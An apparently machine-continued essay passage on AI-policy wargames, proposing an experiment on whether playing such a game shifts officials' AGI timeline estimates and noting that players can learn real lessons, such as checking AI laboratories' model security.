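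An experiment could test whether a game changes players' estimates regardless of whether its date for AGI is right. Organisers might randomly assign 90 officials to the usual game, a version in which AGI is 40 years away, or a waiting list. Each official would estimate the date of AGI before the game, the next day and three months later. If players of the usual game moved their estimates earlier and players of the other version moved theirs later, both games would have been persuasive, even though at least one has the wrong date. People find an event more likely when they can picture it, and playing the President of the United States for four hours helps them do so.

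A player can still learn something true by investigating a question the game raised. An official who lost a two-year lead to one theft in the game may go back to work and ask how well the country's AI laboratories protect their models. The answer will come from inspecting the laboratories, and it would be the same if a die roll had made the theft fail.
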